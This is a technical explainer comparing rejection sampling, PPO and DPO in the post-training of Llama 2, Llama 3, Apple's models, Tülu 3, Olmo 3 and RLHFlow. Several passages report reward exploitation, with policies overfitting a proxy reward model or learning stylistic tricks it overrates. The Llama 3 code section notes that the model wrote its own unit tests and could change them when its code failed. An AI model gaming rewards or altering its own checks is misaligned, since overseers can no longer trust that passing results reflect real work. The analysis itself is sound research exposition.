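where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger budget cannot raise this limit, though it can still lead to exploitation. More data helps only slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They compared best-of-$n$ with an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which reweights a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per prompt by score. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak gold reward under both methods. Because neither method trained a policy, the experiment isolates the limits of the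 reward model from the difficulties of PPO or fine-tuning, and those limits affected both methods similarly.

Another way to delay exploitation is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect of dividing a reinforcement learning run into $k$ equal stretches, each with a newly trained reward model. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, so the benefit grows with the distance the policy travels. RAFT's experiments kept one reward model throughout, while Meta combined repeated rejection sampling with fresh human comparisons and updated reward models in Llama 2. Several of the researchers behind RAFT later moved to preference pairs, and in 2025 compared RAFT with GRPO.

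## The case for rejection sampling first and PPO afterwards: Llama 2

RAFT's developers proposed rejection sampling as a replacement for PPO, but Meta used the two in sequence to train Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of its Llama 2 models. Meta released Llama 2-Chat in 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta trained the first four with rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone, and for V5 it ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model.

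Llama 2 reports that many of its researchers at first preferred supervised training and regarded reinforcement learning as "a somewhat shadowy field", known for its instability. For supervised fine-tuning, they set aside millions of third-party examples in favor of 27,540 answers from their own vendors. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's samples were often as good as the human-written answers, so they moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them for RLHF. This finding also favors rejection sampling, because if an ordinary sample is about as good as a written demonstration, the best of many samples should be a better one to learn from.

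### New comparisons for every version

Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers, picked the better one and graded the difference on a four-step scale that ran up to "significantly better". Meta sampled the two answers from different variants of the model, at varying temperatures, to make them more diverse. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, more than eight times as many as HH-RLHF contains. Lambert estimated in *Llama 2*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the time of the release, that this data would cost about $25 million at market rates.

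The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, so the team could update the reward models along with the policy. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data, and each new version of the policy produces such answers. Before training a new version, the team therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest version. They included answers from the previous version in the same batch, which showed at no extra cost whether the model had become worse. To check for reward exploitation, they also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. They saw no divergence between the two models' scores and suspected that the repeated updates had helped to prevent it. This fits the benefit that Gao and colleagues estimated for retraining the reward model during a run.

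Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model would have to favor full answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones. Both started from chat model checkpoints, so that they would know what the policy knew and would be less likely to reward invented facts. The annotators' grades entered the loss as a margin $m$, which was larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference:

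$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big).$$

In the example about autumn leaves, a margin of 1 raises the loss on the comparison between A and D from 0.05 to 0.14. Training with the margin therefore pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart.

On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%, each on its own kind of data. Agreement was higher where annotators had graded one answer "significantly better", at 80.7% for helpfulness and 94.3% for safety. On the closest pairs it was about 55% for both, little better than chance. A reward model like this can usually keep a bad answer from being selected among many samples, but its choice between two good ones may be close to random, which matters little if the two are equally good.

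### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues say that rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because the model writes $K$ answers to each prompt, while in Meta's PPO it wrote only one. PPO has more depth because each batch of answers comes from a policy already updated on the previous batch, while all the answers in a round of rejection sampling come from the same fixed model.

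The difference in depth was large. A PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and the policy that wrote the answers changed after each one, whereas with rejection sampling it changed once per version. In each iteration, Meta's team sampled 512 answers, split them into eight parts and took one gradient step on each part. Over a run, the model trained on about 102,000 to 205,000 of its own answers.

Breadth helps when good answers are rare. If a model answers a hard question well one time in twenty, 30 samples will include at least one good answer 79% of the time. Depth lets the model build on its own progress, so later batches occasionally contain an answer that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

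The team notes that repeated rounds make the difference less pronounced, since each version of the model generates the training answers for the next. Five rounds form a short, coarse version of PPO's loop. This gives rejection sampling some depth but adds no breadth to PPO. A developer can add breadth to online training by sampling several answers per prompt, as GRPO does.

### The gap between the best and the median answer

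The team sampled up to 100 answers per training prompt and plotted the highest and median rewards against the number of samples. The highest reward rose with more samples, while the median stayed flat. They interpreted the gap between the two curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. If rewards followed a bell curve, the best of 10 answers would average 1.5 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 100 would average 2.5. The first 10 samples would therefore produce more than half of the gap reached with 100.

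The gap probably overstates the real gain, because the reward model may score the selected samples too highly and a fine-tuned model may keep only part of their advantage, as RAFT's model did.

Temperature affects the size of the gap. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.25 lowers the 90% to 85%. Touvron and colleagues found that the temperature giving the highest maximum reward changed during training. For an RLHF version of the model, it was 1.2 to 1.3 with between 10 and 100 samples. Dong and colleagues had warned against going above 1.0 with LLaMA-7B.

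A likely reason is that preference training concentrates probability on fewer answers, so the same temperature gives less variety after each round. The team advises readjusting the temperature as the model changes.

The loss of variety also depended on the prompt. The team sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. Higher temperatures still produced diverse answers to creative prompts such as "Write a poem" after RLHF, but the model increasingly gave the same answer to factual questions whatever the temperature. Extra samples for a factual question therefore give the reward model few distinct answers to rank, and selection is unlikely to correct a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating.

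### Why V3 got worse at rhyming

Up to V3, the team trained each version only on selected answers from the previous version. V3 was better overall but worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. The team noticed this by reading V3's output, and from V4 onward they added the best answers from all earlier versions.

| Version | Source of the selected answers | PPO afterwards |
|---|---|---|
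| V1 | SFT model | No |
| V2 | V1 | No |
| V3 | V2 | No |
| V4 | All earlier versions | No |
| V5 | All earlier versions | Yes |

Touvron and colleagues report that the change considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem, but they give no figures. The reward models and comparisons had also changed by V4, so the older answers may not account for all of the improvement.

The team mentions that each new RLHF version started from the base model, whereas RAFT kept fine-tuning the current one. This may explain how the skill was lost. V3 could pick up what V2 had learned from its selected answers only through the answers that V2 wrote and the reward model picked. If few of those were rhyming poems, or the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, V3 had little to learn the skill from.

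Reusing old answers is a form of replay, a common remedy for forgetting. Lin and colleagues mixed pretraining text into rejection sampling for the same purpose, while Meta used its models' own earlier answers. Reusing those answers makes the data more off-policy.

### One model sampled for every size

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. The team trained the smaller models, including a 34-billion-parameter model that Meta did not release, on the large model's selected answers. This was intended to pass on the large model's abilities, and it also let Meta sample and score $K$ answers from only one model. The team left studying the effect of this distillation to future work. RAFT's experiment with GPT-Neo-2.7B gives some support for this approach.

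In the rejection-sampling stage, the three smaller models were trained by distillation. They trained on their own scored answers only when PPO began.

### The PPO stage

PPO needs a single reward, so the team combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ with a switch:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15, \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

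An answer that looks unsafe therefore gets no credit for being helpful. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. On prompts without a tag, PPO could still reward some of the missed unsafe answers for helpfulness. The team then standardized the combined scores, which made training more stable and kept the scores in balance with the KL penalty.

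| PPO setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$, constant |
| Answers per iteration | 512, in mini-batches of 64 |
| Clip range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$, 7B and 13B | 0.01 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$, 34B and 70B | 0.005 |
| Length of run | 200 to 400 iterations, with early stopping on held-out prompts |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, an iteration took about 330 seconds, so 200 iterations would take about 18 hours and 400 about 37 hours. This is short for a project that lasted several months, but it excludes the engineering work. The software that divided the model among processors made generating answers about 20 times slower. To fix this, the team assembled the full weights on each machine before generation and freed the memory afterwards.

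### V5 with and without PPO

Llama 2 comes closest to an ablation of PPO in a chart of each version's win rate against ChatGPT, which shows V5 both before and after PPO. Meta's own reward models and GPT-4 separately judged the responses to 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Ahead of AI's *LLM Training* points out that V5 was better with PPO than without it, and adds that a model trained with PPO but no rejection sampling would have been an interesting comparison.

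Llama 2-Chat had overtaken ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety by V3, as measured by the in-house reward models. It did so before PPO began, through rejection sampling, new comparison data and better reward models.

The two V5 models show that PPO could still improve a policy after several rounds of rejection sampling. But the one with PPO also had more training, and another round of rejection sampling might have helped as much. Without a PPO-only model, we can't tell whether the earlier rounds were necessary or PPO alone would have done as well. Scores from Meta's own reward models also favor PPO, because PPO directly maximizes them. GPT-4 is a more neutral judge, but a win rate near 60% on 584 prompts has a standard error of two percentage points, so a small difference between the two models could be due to chance.

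With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version of Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters favored it less. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie. Excluding ties, its win rate was about 53%.

Touvron and colleagues describe the order of the two methods without arguing for it. One practical reason to start with rejection sampling is that the team could reuse the selected answers to train later versions and smaller models, while PPO's answers go out of date within minutes. The team intended to alternate, running PPO after each round of rejection sampling and then sampling again from the resulting model, but V5 is the last version they describe. In Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO.

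### Apple's committee of models

In June 2024, Apple announced that it had developed two post-training algorithms, one based on rejection sampling and one on online reinforcement learning, that made its models significantly better at following instructions. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used them to train a model with about 3 billion parameters for its devices and a larger one for its servers.

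The rejection-sampling algorithm, iTeC (iterative teaching committee), uses a committee of the most promising recent models from SFT, rejection sampling, DPO or a variant of it, and online reinforcement learning, along with the best models from earlier rounds. In each round, people compare the committee's answers, and the team updates the reward model and trains new candidates with every method. For each training prompt, the team also samples several answers from every member and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

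Apple chose the best answer to each prompt, instead of the best model overall, because the methods had different strengths. Methods that learn from bad answers as well as good ones, such as DPO and online reinforcement learning, were more effective for mathematics and other reasoning, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning was more effective for writing and following instructions. A committee of models can therefore supply a proof from one model and a letter from another. This would be a strong argument for combining methods, but Apple gives no figures to support it.

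Keeping older models on the committee also guards against the problem Meta had with V3. If an earlier model is still the best at rhyme, its poems can be selected for training. Apple could have old models answer new prompts, whereas Meta reused answers it had kept. As in Llama 2, small models benefited from larger ones, and the final on-device model trained on more than a million answers from the committee. Apple found that more prompts greatly improved small models, while for large models the quality of the data mattered much more than the amount.

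The team also added the selected answers to the SFT data, then ran its online algorithm, MDLOO (mirror descent with leave-one-out estimation). But the order is less clear-cut than in Llama 2, because the committee included models from online training, which generated some of the answers for the next round of SFT.

MDLOO has both breadth and depth. The current policy writes $K$ answers to each prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward $R$, after the KL charge, minus the average reward of the others:

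$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

For the question about leaves, this estimate is +1.6 for A, +1.2 for B, −0.53 for C and −2.27 for D at the first update, when there is no KL penalty. MDLOO needs no critic and, unlike PPO in Llama 2, directly compares answers to the same prompt. Apple reports that this estimate made training more stable and gave better results than the raw reward or a running average as the baseline.

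The "mirror descent" in the name refers to how the algorithm limits each update. In place of PPO's clip, MDLOO charges the policy for moving away from $\pi_k$, the policy at the start of iteration $k$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\,\hat{A}(x,y)\right] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

This penalty is added to the usual one for distance from the reference policy, which is already part of the reward. The company states that MDLOO worked better than PPO in its setting, but again gives no figures. MDLOO differs from the usual PPO in both the advantage estimate and the limit on updates, so the company's statement doesn't show which change mattered.

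Apple also found a better use for annotators' grades than Meta's margin. Its reward model is trained to give the chosen answer a 95% chance of winning when the grade is "significantly better", 85% for "better", 75% for "slightly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these targets correspond to score gaps from 2.94 down to 0.62. Meta's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even for nearly equal answers, while Apple's rises once the gap passes its target. Apple's loss therefore does less to exaggerate small differences.

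A year later, Apple (2025) wrote that it "continued to use" REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an online algorithm with the same advantage estimate as MDLOO, after SFT on both models. Its account of post-training doesn't mention iTeC or MDLOO. Apple still used selection for the math and code SFT data, generating solutions and filtering them by running the code, checking known answers or taking a majority vote. In human evaluations, the models after reinforcement learning beat those after SFT by 16 to 9, or 64% of the comparisons with a winner. Like the results for V5, Apple's results don't include a comparison with another round of rejection sampling.

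Apple made a further gain by changing only the prompts. Its human graders disagreed on 20 to 30% of the comparisons, often because the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure, so Apple trained a separate reward model to find prompts with more consistent preferences. These prompts raised a text-only model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark by 7% over the previous prompt set, and overall satisfaction among human graders by 1.3 to 2.0%.

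## The case for rejection-sampled fine-tuning data followed by DPO: Llama 3

In Llama 3, Meta kept rejection sampling but replaced the PPO stage with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes the post-training of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which Meta released in July 2024 as Llama 3.1. In each of six rounds, the team collected new human comparisons, trained a reward model, used it to select answers for SFT, and then ran DPO.

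### One round of Llama 3

Annotators held conversations with the models and compared two answers at each turn. The answers came from different models, which could differ in their training data and methods, so one might be stronger at code, for example. Annotators rated how much better the preferred answer was on a four-level scale, as they had for Llama 2. They could then improve that answer by editing it or by giving the model feedback. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected. As the models improved, the team asked for harder prompts.

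The reward model started from the pretrained checkpoint and trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The team dropped the margin term that Llama 2 had used in the loss because it helped less as the data grew. They also kept only pairs in which annotators had graded one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other. This removed pairs of similar answers, on which Llama 2's reward models had done little better than chance.

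In the next step, rejection sampling, the team typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers for each annotated prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one with the highest reward. For code prompts, the team used a specialist model that Meta had pretrained on another trillion tokens, mostly code. In later rounds, the team added system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to steer the answers' tone and format. PagedAttention, a memory-management technique that lets all the answers to a prompt share one stored copy of the prompt, helped to more than double the sampling speed.

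The team combined the selected answers with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-written data. It then fine-tuned the pretrained model on this mix, using 8,500 to 9,000 steps for the largest models. As in Llama 2, each round started again from the pretrained model.

Meta then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO, mainly on the newest human comparisons, using $\beta = 0.1$. At each of the three stages (reward model, SFT and DPO), it averaged the weights of models trained at that stage with different data or settings. Lin and colleagues instead averaged a model with an earlier version of itself. Meta doesn't report how much its averaging contributed.

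### Demonstrations from the reward model, preferences from people

SFT and DPO used different data in each round, and different judges.

| Stage | Starting point | Main training data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pretrained model | All human comparisons so far | Annotators |
| SFT | Pretrained model | Best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt, plus synthetic data | Reward model, with programs and Llama models as further filters |
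| DPO | This round's SFT model | Newest human comparisons | Annotators |

For the question about autumn leaves, the reward model scores answers A to D, and only A, the highest-scoring answer, enters the SFT data as a demonstration. Separately, an annotator compares two answers to the same question from two models, and DPO trains on that pair. The reward model's low score for D has no direct effect on either stage.

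A reward model can score 30 answers to every prompt, which would be far too expensive to have people do. But if it overrates a stylistic trick, the policy will learn that trick during SFT. The DPO pairs don't depend on the reward model's scores, so they can correct some of its mistakes. In the early rounds, the data did contain too many apologies and, much as in RAFT's experiment, too many emojis and exclamation marks. The team wrote rules to remove or rebalance these examples.

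The team trained the reward model on every comparison but used only the latest batches for DPO, because it wanted DPO's pairs to resemble what the current policy would write. These pairs were still slightly off-policy, because they came from the previous round's models rather than the new SFT model. The team could also have made pairs from the 10 to 30 answers it had already sampled and scored, without further annotation.

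### Why Meta replaced PPO

The Llama team made "managing complexity" one of three priorities, alongside data and scale. It therefore chose a standard network architecture, and it chose a simple post-training procedure over reinforcement learning algorithms that "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". The team also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

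The claim about compute is easy to believe, since DPO samples no new answers during training and needs no critic. The paper's account of post-training has no table or chart comparing DPO with PPO, so the claim about performance is harder to assess. Meta also doesn't say how large the tested models were, how much effort went into tuning PPO or which reward model it used.

Three months earlier, in April 2024, Meta (2024) had still included PPO in its recipe for the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, alongside SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. It credited both PPO and DPO with large gains in reasoning and coding. It argued that a model sometimes produces the right reasoning for a hard question but fails to select it, and that training on preference rankings teaches it to do so. Rejection sampling also teaches a model to favor its better answers, so this argument supports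 training on ranked answers in general rather than any particular algorithm.

Meta hasn't explained the change, but it may have used PPO on the two smaller models and dropped it at 405 billion parameters, which would fit its remark about compute. Comparing the April and July models wouldn't settle the matter, since the July versions also gained longer context, more languages and tool use. According to Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter post on the April release, DPO was the only new method since Llama 2, and most of the improvement came from cleaner data. Meta likewise attributed some of its biggest gains to careful curation and repeated checks of the annotations. It returned to online reinforcement learning in Llama 4.

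### Two repairs to DPO

The Llama team changed the DPO loss in two ways to make training more stable. The first was to remove special formatting tokens, which mark who is speaking and where a message ends, from the loss for both the chosen and the rejected answer. With the standard loss, some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The team suspected the formatting tokens because they occur in both answers, so DPO pushes the probability of the same token up in one and down in the other. The model may fail to stop if the downward push on the end marker is stronger, or stop too soon if the upward push is stronger.

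The second change dealt with a weakness of DPO described earlier, that the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. The team added an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2 \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

In the earlier example, the log-probability of A fell by 1 and that of D by 5, which lowered the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.51. The new term adds 0.2 for the fall in A, bringing the total to 0.71, so the change no longer lowers the loss. This calculation sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. If the term averages them instead, as many implementations do, the penalty for a 100-token answer is 0.002, a mild correction. Meta doesn't specify which version it used.

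The added term is the same loss used in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, applied to answers that people chose, so a little supervised training continued during Llama 3's DPO stage. Meta reports that both changes helped with stability but gives no scores for either.

### Where rejection sampling fell short

Meta trained Llama 3 to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a mathematical engine. It did not use rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. A single request can require several messages, such as a search followed by reasoning about the results, so annotators compared the model's messages one at a time. If both candidates had serious problems, the annotator edited one, and the conversation continued from the edited version.

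**Training the largest model on its own code.** The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. The 405B model had no larger model to learn from, and in early experiments, training it on its own generated data did not help and could even make it worse. These experiments covered generated data in general, not only best-of-$n$ answers, but they suggest that part of the improvement in Llama 2's smaller models may have come from the stronger teacher rather than from selecting the best answers.

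The team solved the problem for code by running the programs. It generated about a million coding dialogues in the following steps:

1. Llama 3 wrote a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of code, then a solution.
2. A parser and a linter (a program that looks for likely errors without running the code) checked the solution.
3. Llama 3 wrote unit tests, and the team ran them with the solution in an isolated environment.
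4. If any check failed, the model received the error message and revised its work.

Only dialogues that passed every check went into the SFT data. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them. The checks gave the model information that its own outputs lacked, but they were not fully independent of it, because it wrote the tests and could change them when its code failed. The team acknowledges that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program.

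Llama 3's reward model sometimes selected answers that contained faulty code. The team often couldn't check an answer by running it, because the user may have asked for pseudocode or a small edit to a longer program. Instead, earlier versions of Llama 3 scored each answer 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for style, and the team kept only answers that scored 1 on both. At first this lowered benchmark scores, because the filter removed too many answers to difficult prompts. The team then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which returned those prompts to the training data.

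The team also filtered its training data with two general quality scores. An example counted as good on the first if its reward was in the top quarter, and on the second if a Llama model gave it the maximum rating. The two scores often disagreed. The team kept an example if it was good on either score, and reported that this combination found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test set. Accepting anything that passes either filter always finds at least as many good examples as using one filter alone, so this result doesn't show that the combination kept out bad ones. The disagreement matters more for rejection sampling, because it suggests that the "best" of 30 answers may depend heavily on the judge.

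In languages other than English, high temperatures produced more creative answers but sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer. The team drew temperatures at random from 0.2 to 1 in early rounds and settled on 0.6 for the last. It also checked that each answer was in the right language and script before the reward model scored it. Rejection sampling supplied only 18.8% of the multilingual SFT data, compared with 34.6% from translated reasoning problems and 44.2% from existing language datasets.

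For mathematics, Meta sampled several solutions and kept those that reached the correct answer. It also used other reward models, trained to score each step, to remove solutions with faulty reasoning. For both mathematics and code, Meta still selected among generated answers, but no longer relied on a general reward model alone.

### Tülu 3's trial of rejection sampling

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the same pretrained models, Llama 3.1, for a recipe that it published in full. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe three training stages: SFT on 939,344 prompts, DPO on 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model or 334,302 for the 70B, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 30,000 prompts. (These counts differ from the rougher ones in Lambert's later textbook.)

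Tülu used AI models for most of the work that people did in Llama 3. Much of its SFT data came from stronger models, including GPT-4o for mathematics and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code. For the DPO data, the team sampled four answers to each prompt from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Including answers from Tülu's own SFT model gave better results than using only other models' answers.

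The team also tried rejection sampling, which it describes in a section on methods left out of the final recipe. It trained an initial model, sampled $n$ new answers to each SFT prompt, and used a reward model or a language model to choose the best. The rejected answers could supply preference pairs. The team could then run the whole pipeline on the new data and repeat the cycle. The gains were minimal for the compute required, and the team left further work for later. It gives no figures for the size of the trial or the gains.

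Two of its observations help to explain the result. A strong judge was vital, and publicly available models could be poor at picking the best candidate. The method also worked much better when the original answer stayed among the candidates. Since many original answers came from stronger models, Tülu's best sample was probably often no better. By contrast, Meta had found that Llama 2's ordinary samples were often as good as the human demonstrations. Rejection sampling is therefore likely to help when the model's best samples are better than any demonstrations the developer can get elsewhere, and when the judge can identify them.

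The table shows average scores on Ai2's main benchmarks after each stage, with Meta's post-trained versions of the same pretrained models for comparison. The benchmarks differed slightly for the 405B model.

| Size | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
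| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

Tülu 3 beat Meta's models at every size without rejection sampling, but Ai2 had used most of the benchmarks in that comparison to guide its decisions. On benchmarks Ai2 had held out, Meta's models led by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B, though Lambert and colleagues caution that Meta may have used some of these during its own development. The two recipes also differ in far more than rejection sampling, but the comparison shows that a developer can come close to Meta's results without it, at least with access to stronger models' answers.

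### PPO and DPO in Tülu 3

Ai2 published a comparison of PPO and DPO, which Meta did not. In a first test on a public preference dataset, neither the best PPO run (55.5) nor ordinary DPO (55.2) improved on the average score of the early SFT model they started from (55.7). Length-normalized DPO, a variant that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, reached 57.3. But Ai2 tried six configurations of this variant and only two of PPO. The six scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so the choice of settings mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

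Later, the team trained a reward model on one of its DPO datasets and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly below DPO on average. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought PPO might do better with more work. The results support Meta's claim that DPO needs less compute, but they show no large difference in quality.

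Tülu 3 still used PPO for its last training stage, but with a program in place of the reward model. The program gave an answer 10 points if it was correct and none otherwise. This stage raised the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, and its IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4. In separate experiments on GSM8K, adding a reward model's score to the program's score gave worse results than using the program's score alone. PPO's weaker results on instruction following at Meta may therefore have been due as much to the reward model as to the algorithm.

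The team also tested online DPO, which samples pairs from the current policy and has a reward model label them. After 200,000 episodes on math problems, it produced little or no improvement on GSM8K and lowered scores on MATH, a harder test.

### Olmo 3

Ai2 kept the sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for its next models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports further improvements from the reinforcement learning stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) then adapted the sequence to Olmo 3 Think, which has 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions and writes out long reasoning before it answers.

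The team still selected answers for the SFT data, but it didn't use a reward model or sample from the policy itself. For Python problems, it generated up to 16 answers per prompt with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with checkable instructions, it kept only answers that satisfied every constraint. Unlike best-of-$n$, this filter can keep several correct answers to one prompt or none.

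The DPO data were even simpler. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B, another Alibaba model, and the rejected answer from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. No judge compared the two, and the team relied on what it calls delta learning, the principle that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

To test this, the team trained two copies of a 7B model after SFT, one on the chosen answers alone and the other with DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and separate scores for a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a coding benchmark (LiveCodeBench).

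| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores, even though Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. The team suspects that Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than those the model had already seen in SFT, so imitating them no longer helped. Similarly, the 405B model failed to improve on its own data because it had little left to gain from imitation. The drop in scores doesn't show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning would have failed, since the chosen answers came from a different model and nobody had selected them from a larger set.

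The last stage used a modified form of GRPO without a KL penalty, on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language model judged general conversation. The team ran this stage on the 7B model with and without DPO beforehand. SFT alone averaged 70.1, SFT with DPO averaged 72.7, SFT with reinforcement learning averaged 71.9, and all three stages together averaged 74.1. The scores come from single runs, and a 7.5-point difference on one science benchmark accounts for a third of the advantage of including DPO before reinforcement learning. The model with DPO still led on eight of the ten tests. Lambert and colleagues had likewise found that reinforcement learning from a stronger starting model usually gave better test results.

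For the 32B model, generating answers during online training took about five times as much compute as the training itself. The team nevertheless extended the run from 750 steps to 2,300 to produce Olmo 3.1, and stopped only because it ran out of compute, while scores were still rising. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1.

Olmo 3's instruction-following results also differ from Meta's. In the 32B model, DPO lowered the IFEval score from 83.9 to 80.6, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.0, then to 93.8 in the longer run. The large gain is unsurprising because the reinforcement learning prompts included the kinds of constraints that IFEval tests. On AlpacaEval, which measures general chat, DPO instead raised the score from 69.1 to 78.6, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 74.2, then back to 69.1 by the end of the longer run.

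## The case for training on the best and worst samples as a pair: RLHFlow

Llama 3's developers used a reward model to choose the demonstrations and had people choose the preference pairs. Most open projects cannot pay for a steady supply of human comparisons, so RLHFlow, an open post-training project, used a reward model to choose the pairs too. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe the recipe in *RLHF Workflow* and apply it to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. Like RAFT, which three of them had also developed, their loop samples several answers per prompt and scores them, but it then runs DPO on the best and worst answers instead of fine-tuning on the best one alone.

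### Why the team used neither PPO nor a fixed dataset

Like RAFT's developers, the team objected to PPO's memory use and its many settings, which few open projects have the resources to tune on large models. The team did not test PPO and left it for future work.

DPO avoids these difficulties, but open projects usually ran it once, on a fixed dataset of answers from other models. This raises the coverage problem described in the RAFT paper, because a policy can move far from its starting model during training. In Anthropic's 2022 PPO experiments, which the RLHFlow team cites, the KL divergence from the starting model passed 25. A typical answer from such a policy is about $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, times as likely as it was under the starting model. By comparison, best-of-30 gives a divergence of at most 2.43. A dataset collected before training is therefore unlikely to contain the answers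 that the policy tends to give by the end.

### The training loop

The team first fine-tuned the base model on public instruction data. It then trained a reward model on ten public datasets with about 849,000 comparisons. People supplied roughly a third of the judgments, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 supplied the rest.

The team also trained a model that reads two answers together and predicts the better one. This model was more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4% on RewardBench, a test for reward models). But the ordinary reward model needs only one pass per answer to rank $n$ answers, while the pairwise model has to compare them with each other. The team therefore used the ordinary one in a loop of three steps:

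1. Sample $n$ answers to each of 20,000 prompts from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. Score the answers. Keep the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and drop the pair if the two are identical.
3. Add the new pairs to those from earlier iterations and train the policy on them with DPO.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Iterations | 3, with 60,000 prompts in total |
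| Longest answer | 2,048 tokens |
| DPO coefficient $\beta$ | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Batch size | 128 |
| Passes over the pairs | 2 per iteration |
| Reference policy | SFT model throughout |

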